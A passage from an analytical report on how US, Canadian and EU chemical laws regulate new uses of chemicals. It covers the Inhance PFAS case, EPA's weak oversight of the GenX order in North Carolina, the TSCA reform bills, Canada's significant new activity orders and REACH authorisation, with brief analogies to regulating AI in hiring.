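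### Testing the case for EPA's reading

The best argument for EPA's reading is that companies should have to find out about their own existing uses. A company is usually better placed than a regulator to learn what its own process produces, and EPA cannot inspect every factory before it writes a rule. In its statement on the orders, EPA said that Inhance had five years, from the proposal in 2015 to the final rule in 2020, to report that it was making long-chain PFAS. If an unreported use keeps its protection indefinitely, a firm has little reason to report it, and a firm that suspects it is making a listed chemical may even be better off not testing.

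EPA also had some support in the statute, which refers to a use that the agency "has determined" is a significant new use. The agency argued that "significant new use" was therefore a term of art, whose meaning depends on EPA's rules rather than on a dictionary definition.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it fits Inhance badly. A five-year window to report doesn't help a company that doesn't know it has anything to report. Testing was also less routine then than it is now. EPA released its method for detecting PFAS in oily products in September 2021 and its method for testing the walls of containers in February 2024. Inhance might still have discovered the PFAS earlier if it had looked. The court considered what Inhance knew but did not examine in detail what a careful company would have found out.

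But if Inhance had tested its containers in 2016 and reported the result, EPA would presumably have excluded fluorination from the rule. EPA had said it would leave out ongoing uses, and it did exclude the others that firms reported. It would then have needed section 6 to restrict fluorination. Because Inhance didn't report, EPA lost several years in which it could have worked on a section 6 rule, but it didn't lose any power under section 5. On EPA's reading of section 5, a firm that failed to report would lose the protection that section 6 gives to existing businesses. Congress could enact such a penalty, but section 5 doesn't contain one.

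Under EPA's reading, whether a use was new would have depended on the agency's files, which a firm cannot easily check. If two companies had run the same process since 1983, only the one that had written to EPA could have continued. To be safe, a manufacturer would have had to examine all its processes, including their unintended products, each time EPA proposed to list another chemical.

The court therefore probably had the better reading of the statute, but it left the problem of incentives unsolved. Its fair-notice ground helps a firm that was unaware, but its first ground would also protect a firm that knew what it was making and kept quiet, because that firm's process would be just as old.

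The decision also leaves some doubt about EPA's policy of treating a use as new if it begins between the proposal and the final rule. The court described section 5 as covering significant new uses only before first manufacture. A firm that started during that period might cite this wording to argue that its use already existed when the rule took effect. Inhance started 32 years before the proposal, so the judges did not have to consider such a case. EPA has continued to apply its policy in later rules.

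### What has happened since the decision

In May 2024 the government dropped its enforcement suit against Inhance. E&E News' *EPA ditches forever chemicals suit* quotes no ruling that forced it to. Bob Sussman, a lawyer for the campaign groups PEER and the Center for Environmental Health, pointed out that the Pennsylvania court was in a different circuit and did not have to follow the Fifth Circuit. By dropping the suit, EPA gave up the chance to have a second court rule on what "new" means.

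The two groups, which had first traced the contamination to Inhance's process, had tried to sue the company themselves. A judge in Washington dismissed their case in April 2023 because EPA was already "diligently prosecuting" its own case, as PEER's *PFAS Fluorinated Container Citizens' Suit Dismissed Without Prejudice* (2023) reports. The groups then joined EPA's case, which the government abandoned 13 months later.

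In April 2024 they and five other organisations had already petitioned EPA to use section 6 to prohibit the PFOA, PFNA and PFDA that form when firms fluorinate plastic containers. EPA granted the petition that July, which committed it to start an "appropriate proceeding" promptly but not to issue a ban. On 30 September it asked the public for information on the number, location and uses of fluorinated containers, alternatives to fluorination, and ways of reducing the risk. It received more than 38,000 comments.

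EPA may have had a legal reason to move cautiously. A law firm's memorandum, republished in part by IHMM, a body for hazardous-materials professionals, argued that it was unclear whether EPA could go straight to a section 6 rule on the facts available. The petitioning groups thought the agency had more than enough evidence. PEER and the Center for Environmental Health sued EPA in July 2024, arguing that its information about PFOA had triggered duties to begin substantive regulation within 180 days and to take Inhance to court.

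The district court dismissed the groups' suit. According to ELR's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin* (2026), it held that the request for comment satisfied any duty to act on the risk, and that nothing had triggered a duty to sue. On 1 May 2026 the appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the dismissal because the groups had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. It did not decide whether EPA had done enough. As Desharnais explains in *D.C. Circuit Rejects Proposed Expansion of Associational Standing*, neither group has members in the traditional sense, and the court refused to treat their staff, board and supporters as equivalent.

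EPA does not appear to have proposed a section 6 rule for the containers since then. PEER said in a press release of 24 September, *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026), that Inhance-type containers were still in production and that EPA was resisting PEER's efforts to stop it. PEER is an opponent in this dispute, but its account is consistent with the public record. No federal restriction on the process seems to be in force, more than two years after EPA granted the petition and nearly three years after it concluded that only a ban would be enough.

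### The missing record of existing uses

The same press release concerns a more basic failure by EPA, whose website said for years that companies had phased out the manufacture and import of PFOA in the United States. In October 2025 PEER filed a formal complaint that this was false. In The New Lede's *EPA accused of misleading public about ongoing production of harmful PFAS* (2025), Betsy Southerland, a former senior EPA scientist, named Inhance's containers as a remaining source of PFOA. EPA removed the statement in September 2026 and wrote instead that companies may produce, import and use quantities of PFOA. PEER called this an admission that production continues, which goes a little further than EPA's wording. Still, EPA had left the old statement online for more than two years after ordering Inhance to stop making PFOA.

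A new-use rule depends on a reliable record of existing uses. If the record omits a long-standing use, the agency may wrongly accuse a lawful business of breaking the rule, or may discover too late that the use it most wanted to review is exempt. For PFOA, which had been in commerce for decades, EPA relied largely on firms to recognise that a Federal Register notice applied to them.

EPA has since tried to collect better information. An October 2023 rule requires firms that made or imported PFAS, or articles containing them, in any year from 2011 to 2022 to report information including the chemicals' identities, uses, volumes and byproducts. *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule* (Bergeson, 2026) puts the expected cost to companies at nearly a billion dollars. Firms were due to start reporting in November 2024, but EPA has postponed the date several times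 under both the Biden and Trump administrations. In April 2026, EPA moved the start to 31 January 2027 at the latest, according to *EPA delays TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS reporting timeline again* (J. J. Keller, 2026).

In November 2025 EPA also proposed to exempt byproducts, impurities and imported articles from the reporting rule. The exemptions would spare many firms the expense of tracing chemicals they never meant to make or buy. But the PFAS in Inhance's containers are an unintended byproduct, so the exemptions could exclude the kind of use that EPA missed in 2015.

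Even a reporting rule without exemptions would only collect what firms know or can find out. Inhance had run its process for decades, but EPA would have learned of the PFAS in time only if somebody had tested the containers before July 2020. An employer may likewise not know that its recruitment software contains a general-purpose model.

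## GenX in North Carolina and how EPA checks compliance

In 2009 EPA and the chemical company DuPont signed an order that required DuPont to capture 99% of the GenX chemicals that its manufacturing would otherwise release. GenX chemicals are PFAS, like the ones in Inhance's containers. EPA's files didn't include Inhance's process, but EPA had reviewed GenX as a new chemical and negotiated the order's conditions itself. Even so, EPA didn't inspect the North Carolina plant until eight years later, and only after local journalists reported that GenX was in a river.

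### What the order required

In 2008, DuPont filed premanufacture notices for two GenX chemicals, which withstand heat and cold, resist breaking down, and have nonstick properties. According to *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020), a report by EPA's Office of Inspector General, EPA concluded that it had too little information for a reasoned evaluation. It also thought that the chemicals might present an unreasonable risk if uncontrolled, and that substantial quantities would probably enter the environment. Any one of these findings is enough for EPA to issue an order.

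DuPont had to recover the chemicals from all its waste water and air emissions, and destroy or recycle them, at an overall efficiency of 99%, so up to 1% could escape. EPA let DuPont decide how to reach 99%. The company also had to give workers protective equipment, test the chemicals for harmful effects, and send EPA the results.

EPA staff told the inspector general that this level was stringent but achievable. They also said that orders more commonly forbid releases or set a numerical limit, as EPA later did for the spray-foam polymer. A percentage is harder for an outsider to check. Anyone with the right equipment can sample a river and compare it with a limit in parts per billion. To verify 99% efficiency, an inspector has to know how much of the chemical entered every waste stream, including leaks, and how much remained after treatment. Most of those figures come from the company. A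 percentage also doesn't cap the total released, so a plant that doubled its production could release twice as much and still comply.

EPA's chemicals office negotiated the order without consulting the enforcement office about the requirement. The enforcement office would be responsible for checking the figure and might have raised these problems.

### Eight years without an inspection

After 2009, the chemicals office tracked the tests that the order required. It could show the inspector general a spreadsheet of what the company had submitted, and it knew of no problems with the testing. Until June 2017, EPA verified compliance only by reviewing this information. DuPont transferred the business to Chemours in 2015.

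The plant, Fayetteville Works, stands beside the Cape Fear River. When the press reports appeared in June 2017, EPA headquarters asked Region 4, the office responsible for North Carolina, to inspect it, and regional staff and contractors did so on 28 and 29 June. Region 4 had not known the order existed and had to ask headquarters for a copy. Its staff said they didn't know all the orders headquarters had negotiated with firms in their region. An inspector visiting the plant in 2012 for some other reason would therefore probably not have known to ask about the 99%.

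In February 2019, EPA sent Chemours a notice of violation that covered Fayetteville Works and a plant in West Virginia. The EPA Office of Inspector General says the notice alleged no breach of the 2009 order at Fayetteville. *EPA Citation to Chemours Shows Enforcement Push Under TSCA*, an alert from the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, reports that EPA accused Chemours of failing to control waste water and emissions as the order required. The two accounts can both be correct if that accusation concerned only the West Virginia plant.

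Fayetteville Works may therefore have complied with the order even while GenX entered the river. The releases may have fallen within the permitted 1%, or come from something the order didn't cover. EPA said in the notice that it was still investigating. For eight years, EPA had no independent evidence of whether the plant complied. North Carolina negotiated its own order with Chemours in 2019, requiring the company to deal with all sources of PFAS at the plant.

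### What EPA promised to change

One of the inspector general's two recommendations in May 2020 was that the enforcement office should review and approve any conditions it would later have to check. EPA offered the office "a consultation role", but the inspector general rejected the offer because it did not explicitly include approval. That July, Dunn (2020), the head of the chemicals office, wrote in *Response to the Office of Inspector General Final Report* that a procedure for review and approval had been in place since June. This met the recommendation, at least on paper.

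The other recommendation was to send each order to the relevant regional office and confirm that it had arrived. EPA said that contractors wrote to the regions about new orders, but it had no policy on who informed the contractors or who checked that the letters arrived. Instead of adopting the recommendation as written, EPA promised a searchable database of orders by 31 December 2020, which the inspector general accepted. EPA said it had already put details of the orders, including the plants they covered, into an internal database and shared it with the regions. There seems to be no public confirmation that it finished the promised search tool. A database is also a weaker safeguard than a letter with confirmed receipt, because it helps only inspectors who think to search it.

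Ten years earlier, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010) had already found that the same two offices worked independently and shared too little information. EPA had also agreed with that report's recommendations.

### How often EPA inspected

The 2010 report has the clearest figures on inspections under the main chemical provisions of TSCA, which EPA calls "core TSCA". These provisions include the rules on new chemicals and new uses, but also those on testing, reporting, imports and exports. EPA did 56 of these inspections in fiscal year 2008, down from 114 in 2005. The inspector general put the number of regulated firms and other entities at "hundreds of thousands".

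If that means at least 200,000, EPA inspected no more than one in about 3,600 that year, or 0.03%. If the true number was 500,000, the rate was about one in 9,000. The rate can't be calculated more precisely because EPA had no complete list of the firms, and neither the enforcement office nor the regional inspectors could say how many there were. But they knew that the number of manufacturers was falling and the number of importers was rising, which worried the inspectors because they thought importers were more likely to break the rules.

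The rate for firms under an order or a new-use rule may have been higher than the average, since most regulated entities presumably handled no chemical covered by one. The inspector general found that EPA did not allocate inspectors by risk, though it could have concentrated on the few thousand plants that mattered most. Three of its ten regions had one full-time inspector each, and until shortly before the report two inspectors in Denver covered the other seven. Two of those seven regions had large concentrations of chemical manufacturers and importers but no TSCA inspector of their own.

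Region 4, the office that didn't know about the GenX order, was one of the three with its own inspector, which made it one of the better-equipped offices at the time.

These figures predate the 2016 amendments, and a recent count on the same basis is hard to find, so they can't show how often EPA inspects firms now. The GenX case suggests that the weaknesses lasted until at least 2017. The missing list of firms matters as much as the number of inspectors, because an agency can't visit a firm it doesn't know about. A regulator of AI uses would have the same difficulty with employers that use AI to rank applicants, unless those employers had to register first.

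EPA's inspectors also paid more attention to small firms, on the assumption that large ones knew the rules and were more inclined to follow them. DuPont's record doesn't fit that assumption well. In 2005 it paid a penalty of about $10 million, then the largest under TSCA, for failing over two decades to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk. EPA got the evidence in 2001 from a lawyer representing residents of Ohio and West Virginia, not from monitoring the company. Four years after the settlement, EPA signed the GenX order with DuPont and relied on the information the company sent in.

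### Penalties for starting a use without notice

EPA punishes firms that fail to file a significant new use notice, but examples are few and the public record of them is thin. The most recent is in AI Analytics' *Borealis Compounds Inc*, a copy of an entry in EPA's enforcement database. In fiscal year 2025 EPA penalised Borealis for starting a listed use of a chemical without filing. The firm had also failed to give exposed workers suitable respirators or the required hazard training, and had left 12 chemicals out of a 2020 report on production and imports. Because EPA pursued all of these breaches in one case, the penalty does not show how much a firm would be fined for a missing notice alone. The public cannot learn which chemical the workers were breathing because the firm claimed the chemical's identity as confidential.

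An older entry, AI Analytics' *Nippon Paint (USA), Inc*, covers a fiscal year 2004 case in which the company did not file a significant new use notice and submitted a false import certification. EPA issued a final order with a penalty, but the entry does not give the amount.

EPA also accused Chemours of breaching a new-use rule that, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell, required firms to make GenX compounds in an enclosed process. Chemours allegedly failed to file significant new use notices, and EPA blacked out much of its notice of violation to protect confidential business information, according to the trade magazine Compoundings (2019). These were allegations, and a notice of violation carries no penalty by itself. A company spokeswoman said Chemours had since made changes to address some of the issues, according to the Associated Press' *EPA Issues Violations to Chemical Company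 in N.C., W.Va*. In the Inhance case, which also began with a notice of violation, the government later dropped its suit.

Better figures exist for TSCA in general, mostly for failures to report data. EPA (2025) announced a $112,155 penalty for Miller Waste Mills, a Minnesota firm that had not reported four imported chemicals. BASF, a far larger company, paid $700,000 for similar violations, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA has finalized settlement with BASF*. Neither case involved a new-use rule.

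The Miller and BASF penalties allow a rough calculation of how well penalties might deter a firm from skipping a notice. EPA estimates that filing one costs a large business $45,496. If the penalty for not filing were the same as Miller's, a firm that cared only about money would file only if it had more than about a 40% chance of being caught. At BASF's penalty, a 6.5% chance would be enough. Real firms also care about their reputation and about having to halt production, which makes filing more attractive. But a firm that files has to wait for EPA's review and may end up under an order, which can cost much more than the filing.

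The size of penalties has affected EPA's own priorities too. A manager in the enforcement office told the inspector general before the 2010 report that TSCA struggled to compete for resources with programmes that imposed fines of $10 million. EPA completed only 193 administrative actions for core TSCA violations from 1996 to 2008, about 15 a year. EPA's *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025), adopted that January, set a new framework for calculating the penalties the agency seeks in such cases. It is too early to tell whether this will change how many cases EPA brings.

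### Secret identities and missing tests

Outside scrutiny matters more when an agency inspects so little. For GenX, journalists prompted the first inspection. But secrecy weakens this scrutiny, because outsiders can't easily look for a chemical if they don't know its name, who makes it or where.

In 2010, an EPA official estimated for the agency's Office of Inspector General that up to 90% of premanufacture notices contained confidentiality claims. About half of the reports in which firms disclosed newly discovered risks also contained such claims. EPA did not systematically check whether the claims were justified. Some of the information that firms claimed was confidential appeared in their own advertising, and most claims had no expiry date. After one review, EPA found that it had withheld information on 530 chemicals without any request from the firms that submitted it. Only staff with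 a special clearance could see confidential files, which also slowed information sharing inside EPA.

Firms now have to do more to support a confidentiality claim. Six manufacturers interviewed for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, described trouble supporting their claims in EPA's online filing system. One complained that it must answer six questions for every claim, which it estimated took three times as long as the old method. This suggests that the requirement has some force, but it is little evidence of how often EPA rejects a claim. Secrecy can also hurt firms. Another manufacturer complained that EPA had judged its chemical by comparing it with others whose identities the agency would not disclose, so the company could not tell whether the comparison was fair.

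These comparisons are common because test results are scarce. EPA managers said in the 2010 report that about half of premanufacture notices contained no test data, and close to 85% contained no toxicity data. Those percentages are old, but the law still requires no testing for a notice. EPA also relies on computer models. A 1994 review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that the models predicted harm to wildlife well but were much weaker at predicting general effects on human health.

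Conditions in an order are therefore often a precaution against harms that EPA has only predicted. That makes later checks more valuable, since they could show whether the prediction was right. In practice, EPA relied on firms for these checks too. It told Congress that 100% of the new chemicals entering commerce in fiscal years 2005 and 2006 posed no unreasonable risk. It had calculated that figure from risks that manufacturers reported, and the law did not require manufacturers to test regularly for risks.

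### Slow reviews and the advantage for older chemicals

Firms that do file face long delays. GAO found that EPA met the initial 90-day deadline in fewer than 10% of the premanufacture reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. In almost all the late cases, EPA got the firm to agree to pause the review period. Firms have good reason to agree, because EPA must restrict a chemical if it has to decide without enough information.

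The 2016 amendments explain much of the delay. Before then, EPA dropped about 80% of premanufacture notices from review at an early stage and fully reviewed only the rest. Now it must make a finding on every one. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), the agency had too few staff to meet the deadlines or finish writing the guidance its reviewers were supposed to follow. GAO also reported that EPA had trouble recruiting and keeping staff. The caseload is not enormous, with 192 notices and 242 exemption requests received in fiscal year 2024.

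For its 2025 report, GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers that had filed notices between October 2021 and April 2024. Sixteen said they had experienced delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, and ten said it had cost them money. One had withdrawn a bid to supply the government because it would have owed penalties if EPA's review had delayed production. GAO chose the firms at random within certain categories, but 19 are too few to represent the industry, and GAO did not check everything they said. All of them had an interest in faster approval.

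Six of the 19 said that the process favours existing chemicals. A customer who needs a solvent by spring will buy the old one if the new one is still under review. One manufacturer added that its new chemical would probably come under a significant new use rule, while the one it was meant to replace would not. That second point fits how the law works, because EPA mostly writes new-use rules after reviewing a new chemical, so a substance that has been on the market since before 1976 may never have come under one.

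The delay prolongs exposure to a worse chemical if the new solvent is safer, but it protects people if the solvent turns out to be another GenX. EPA can't know which is true until it has reviewed the solvent, so the better remedy is to make reviews faster without making them less thorough, which takes staff and money.

### Fees and the 2026 reform bills

Congress has long expected the industry to pay part of the cost. Until the 2016 amendments, the law capped the fee for a premanufacture notice at $2,500. In the five years to 2008, fees covered about 11% of the cost of reviewing these notices, and the money went to the Treasury rather than to EPA. The amendments let EPA collect up to 25% of the cost of its main chemical programmes, capped at $25 million a year. Collections were erratic at first, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General: $2.7 million for fiscal year 2019, $5.5 million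 for 2020, $28.6 million for 2021 and $5 million for 2022. EPA's budget for chemical reviews in 2023 was $82.8 million.

Fees now pay for roughly a quarter of the new chemicals programme, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). EPA's authority to charge them was due to expire on 30 September 2026. This gave Congress a reason to reopen the law, and Republicans in each chamber released a draft bill early that year.

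The House draft came first, in January. Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026) reports that it would speed up the approval of new chemicals and narrow the concerns that EPA could raise about them. The draft would give priority to chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits and to those needed for national security or critical supply chains. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* notes that it would also change section 6, including how EPA evaluates and manages the risks of existing chemicals.

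The Senate draft followed in February and focuses on reviews of new chemicals. It would extend the authority to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). At a hearing on 4 March, Republicans and industry representatives called the present law burdensome, and Democrats replied that EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026). Environmental groups told Borst (2026), in *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, that the draft was "worse than we could have imagined". In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates warned the Senate that weakening the law would put children at risk, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*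 (2026).

The Democrats' objection about staff is hard to answer. If EPA already misses the current deadline because it has too few reviewers, a shorter one won't help unless the agency looks less closely at each chemical. Faster approval also wouldn't fix the failure in North Carolina, where EPA had finished its review and imposed conditions but didn't check whether the company was meeting them.

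Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a temporary spending law signed on 2 September extended EPA's authority to charge fees only until 11 December 2026. Democrats then won control of both chambers of the next Congress. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) forecasts that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, since they raise revenue, but would probably leave the rest of TSCA alone.

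## Use-by-use rules for chemicals in Canada and the European Union

A US firm that files a significant new use notice must wait for EPA's finding, however late it comes. Canada has a similar law, but it lets the firm start the new use if the government has not acted within a fixed period. The European Union leaves most new uses to the firms in the supply chain and requires official approval only for a list of especially dangerous substances.

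### What Canada treats as a new activity

Canada keeps an inventory of chemicals in commerce, the Domestic Substances List. A firm can put a listed substance to a new use without giving notice, unless the substance is marked on the list as subject to the "significant new activity" provisions of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999.

The act, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, covers any activity that may release a substance in a significantly greater quantity or concentration than before, or in significantly different circumstances. The ministers of the environment and of health judge what is significant. A firm can therefore begin a new activity by doing the same thing on a much larger scale.

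Under Environment Canada and Health Canada's *Policy on the Use of Significant New Activity Provisions*, officials consider these provisions when they reasonably suspect that a new activity could create or increase a risk. The departments acknowledge that using the provisions implies that some new uses may be acceptable. If officials suspect that no new use would be acceptable, they may choose a ban instead. Critics of the US asbestos rule made a similar point about notice rules.

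Each order defines the activities for one substance or a group of similar ones, and some definitions are very narrow. The Canada Gazette's *Order 2026-87-04-01 Amending the Domestic Substances List* (2026) covers a silicone-containing polymer used in cosmetics and consumer products. A firm must give notice before making a product that sprays the polymer in particles of 10 micrometres or less, small enough to inhale, if the polymer makes up at least 1% of the product. A hand cream containing the same polymer would not require a notice. The firm must also submit an inhalation study or equivalent information, because the ministers want to assess the risk from inhalation.

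As in the United States, this requirement came from a review of a new chemical. The ministers imposed it in March 2019 and kept it when they added the polymer to the list in May 2026. Competitors therefore never had a period when the polymer was listed without conditions. US law can allow such a period, as it did with the spray-foam polymer.

### Who must file in Canada, and what happens if the government does not answer

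Any person or company that plans to use, make or import the substance for a listed activity must file. This duty is broader than the US one, which mostly exempts businesses that only use a chemical. A supplier can file on behalf of its clients, who then may not have to file themselves. Anyone who passes on the substance must tell the recipient about the duty, although orders often exempt finished consumer products and cosmetics. Unlike US rules, the Canadian provisions don't require a supplier to stop deliveries to a customer that ignores the duty.

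When a firm in Canada decides whether an order applies, it must also consider information it could reasonably obtain, including from its offices abroad. However, the act exempts impurities and the products of incidental reactions. A process like Inhance's, in which PFAS formed unintentionally, might fall under that exemption, so the Canadian law might not have covered it either.

The firm usually has to file 90 days before it starts the new activity, or 180 days if the government has already classified the substance as toxic. The ministers have the same number of days to assess the filing and can extend that period by up to its original length. According to the Government of Canada's *Significant new activity under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999*, there is no fee, unlike in the United States. The required tests may cost more than a fee would. For eight substances in a March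 2026 order, a firm must provide studies of short-term and repeated exposure, skin reactions and genetic damage. The ministers can waive such requirements but must publish the name of any firm that receives a waiver.

If the ministers suspect that the substance is or could become toxic, they have until the period ends to impose conditions, prohibit its manufacture or import, or ask for more data. A prohibition lapses after two years unless the government has published a proposed regulation by then. If the ministers do none of these things in time, the firm may begin.

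This default protects firms from the delays that US manufacturers complain about, but it works well only if the regulator has enough reviewers to meet the deadline. EPA has usually missed its initial deadline for premanufacture reviews. Under the Canadian rule, many chemicals could have reached the US market without a finding, unless the agency had worked faster or asked for more data to gain time.

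### Example: epichlorohydrin in consumer products

Epichlorohydrin is a raw material for epoxy resins, which manufacturers use in food-can linings, flooring and adhesives. In 2009 the Canadian government concluded that it was toxic to human health because it may cause cancer. In 2012 the government required notice of any new activity involving more than 100 kg of the chemical a year, rather than banning it, because exposure from existing uses was low.

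Firms filed several notices for industrial and commercial uses, and officials concluded that these uses were unlikely to present a significant risk. They remained concerned about consumer products. The Canada Gazette's *Order 2024-87-20-01 Amending the Domestic Substances List* (2025) therefore replaced the broad trigger with two narrower ones:

- using epichlorohydrin to make a consumer product that contains at least 0.1% of it by weight;
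- importing more than 10 kg of it a year in consumer products that contain at least 0.1%.

A factory that wants to turn five tonnes of epichlorohydrin a year into resin for circuit boards no longer has to file. A Canadian firm that wants to add it to a household glue at 0.2% concentration must file 180 days in advance, however little glue it plans to make. An importer of the same glue can bring in 4,000 kg a year without filing, because that amount contains only 8 kg of epichlorohydrin, but must file before importing 6,000 kg, which contains 12 kg. Each firm can work out whether it must file from its recipe and sales plan.

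The notice has to describe the product, how people will use it, its concentration of epichlorohydrin and the quantity the firm expects to sell. The firm must also provide any other relevant safety data it can reasonably obtain, and the result of any review by another government agency.

In this case the notices worked as intended. Officials learned from them how industry was using the substance, and used that evidence to stop requiring notices they didn't need. But the government announced in January 2017 that it intended to change the rule and didn't issue the order until eight years later, so firms remained under the broader duty in the meantime.

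### How Canada reviewed its older orders

The change for epichlorohydrin was part of a wider review that Environment Canada announced in January 2015, according to Bergeson & Campbell. The first requirements of this kind dated from 2001, and officials thought many did not reflect current evidence and drafting practice. The Government of Canada's *Significant New Activity orders and notices of the Chemicals Management Plan* divides the older requirements into six groups, with more than 400 entries in total. It lists 69 substances whose requirements the government removed between December 2014 and July 2017.

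The largest batch was 33 substances that the government had brought under the rules in 2008 and 2009 because of suspected ecological risks. A new assessment in March 2017 found that they were no longer an environmental or health concern. The Canada Gazette's *Order 2017-112-05-01 Amending the Domestic Substances List* (2017) explains that the requirements were therefore no longer warranted. The substances stayed on the inventory, and firms could use them in new ways without filing.

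For most of the others, the government kept the duty to file but changed what triggers it. The Canada Gazette's *Order 2026-87-20-01 Amending the Domestic Substances List* (2026) revised the requirements for 161 substances, after a review found the usual threshold of 100 kg a year unnecessarily low for some of them. The threshold is now 1,000 kg for 73 substances and 10,000 kg for another 33. For many of those that could harm people through consumer products, the order sets a separate import threshold of 10 kg. The government said it didn't know whether the changes would produce more notices or fewer.

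The same order brought 54 more substances under the rules, after a delay that shows how slowly the system can move. Officials had surveyed which substances were in commerce and identified 1,009 that Canadian firms together used in amounts of no more than 1,000 kg a year. They decided that 54 of these could pose a risk if use increased, and announced in December 2016 that they planned to require notices for them. Two industry commenters replied, neither objected, and the government didn't change its proposed definitions, but it still took more than nine years to issue the order. Until then, a firm could have greatly increased its use of any of the 54 without filing a notice.

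The surveys gave Canada a record of existing uses that didn't depend on firms noticing a proposed rule. EPA had no such record in the Inhance case. But the Canadian government completed the second survey in 2012, so its record was 14 years old when the order took effect. The order doesn't restrict existing activities, but it has no cut-off date like those EPA uses, so a firm that expanded its use in 2020 may not know whether it is continuing an existing activity or has started a new one.

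### How the EU passes information along the supply chain

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), took effect in 2007. A firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and state which uses the registration covers. At ten tonnes a year or more, the firm must also assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the assessment must describe how customers can carry out each covered use safely, for example with a certain type of ventilation. The supplier sends this description, called an "exposure scenario", to customers with the safety data sheet.

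Suppose a supplier has registered a solvent for use in sealed reactors, and a customer wants to put it in spray cans. Article 37 gives the customer the right to tell the supplier about this use in writing and ask for it to be covered. The customer must provide enough detail for the supplier to write an exposure scenario. For a registered substance, the supplier must assess the use within a month or before its next delivery, whichever is later. If the supplier concludes, for health or environmental reasons, that it can't support spraying, it must explain why in writing to both the customer and ECHA.

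The customer may prefer not to ask, since the supplier may also sell to its competitors. It can instead look for another supplier that covers spraying, or assess the use itself in a chemical safety report. If it does its own assessment, Article 38 requires it to report the use to ECHA before the use begins. The report to ECHA identifies the customer, the substance and the supplier, and briefly describes the use, but doesn't include the safety assessment. A customer that uses less than a tonne a year can generally skip the full assessment but must still report that it is relying on the exemption.

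The firm notifies ECHA of the use but does not need its approval. The firm decides whether its own plan is safe, and the agency may never examine the reasoning. This is a serious weakness if the firm is careless or wants a particular answer.

REACH covers uses that the agency has not anticipated. In the United States and Canada, officials must list a new use before the rules apply to it. In the EU, a customer must report whenever it uses a substance outside the conditions its supplier has covered, with exceptions mainly for small quantities and lower-hazard substances. Article 38 also applies to firms that are "continuing" a use, so a dispute over the word "new", like the one in the Inhance case, is unlikely to arise.

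The exchange works because a chemical comes with a data sheet and a supplier who can answer questions. Similarly, a recruiter who uses a general-purpose model could in principle ask its vendor to cover ranking applicants. The vendor might then have to pass the request to the developer, as a chemical distributor passes a customer's up the supply chain.

### When the EU requires approval for each use

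REACH is much stricter about substances on its authorisation list, which include some that cause cancer or persist in the environment. After a date set for each substance, nobody may use it without authorisation unless the use is exempt. A supplier may apply to cover its customers' uses as well as its own. Those customers can then rely on the authorisation if they keep to its conditions, and they must notify ECHA within three months of their first delivery.

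ECHA's committees give opinions on the risks, economic effects and alternatives. The European Commission then decides, with a vote by the member states. If the applicant can't show that the risk is adequately controlled, it must show that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Many carcinogens have no known safe level of exposure, so only this second route is available for them.

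An application by a supplier can save hundreds of small firms from preparing their own. But the supplier must then describe what all those firms do and show that none of them has a good substitute for the chemical.

### Chromium trioxide and the limits of a broad application

Chromium trioxide can give metal parts a hard coat of chrome or protect them against corrosion. It also causes cancer and genetic mutations. The EU put it on the authorisation list in 2013. Firms that wanted to keep using it after September 2017 while they waited for a decision had to apply by March 2016.

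A group of suppliers including Chemservice submitted an application covering many downstream firms, and the Commission approved it at the end of 2020. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide* reports that the European Parliament challenged the approval and that the court decided the case on 20 April 2023.

The court annulled the authorisation for three broad uses of chromium trioxide: functional chrome plating, surface treatment in the aerospace industry, and surface treatment in "various industry sectors", including construction, cars, metal manufacturing and general engineering. It also annulled the authorisation for mixing chromium trioxide into products for those uses. A narrower use, the treatment of tin-plated steel, was unaffected only because Parliament hadn't challenged it.

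The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025) draws three main points from the judgment. An applicant must describe the use precisely enough for a meaningful analysis of alternatives. It must justify both the function and the level of performance it needs from the substance. Its exposure data must represent all the sites the application covers. If it has no measurements from some sites, it must show that conditions there are similar enough to those at the measured sites.

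The first point matters because a substitute can work for one use and fail for another. Suppose one application covers both aircraft landing gear and decorative door handles, and a substitute coating fails on the landing gear but works on the handles. If the applicant treats both as "surface treatment", it can't give a single correct answer about whether a suitable alternative exists. An authorisation for the whole category could then allow the carcinogen on door handles because aircraft makers need it.

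The Commission, which lost the case, calls these points "clarifications". The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a Danish summary of the judgment, more bluntly attributes the annulment to an inadequate risk assessment and deficient information about alternatives, which meant that the Commission had not properly weighed the benefits against the risks.

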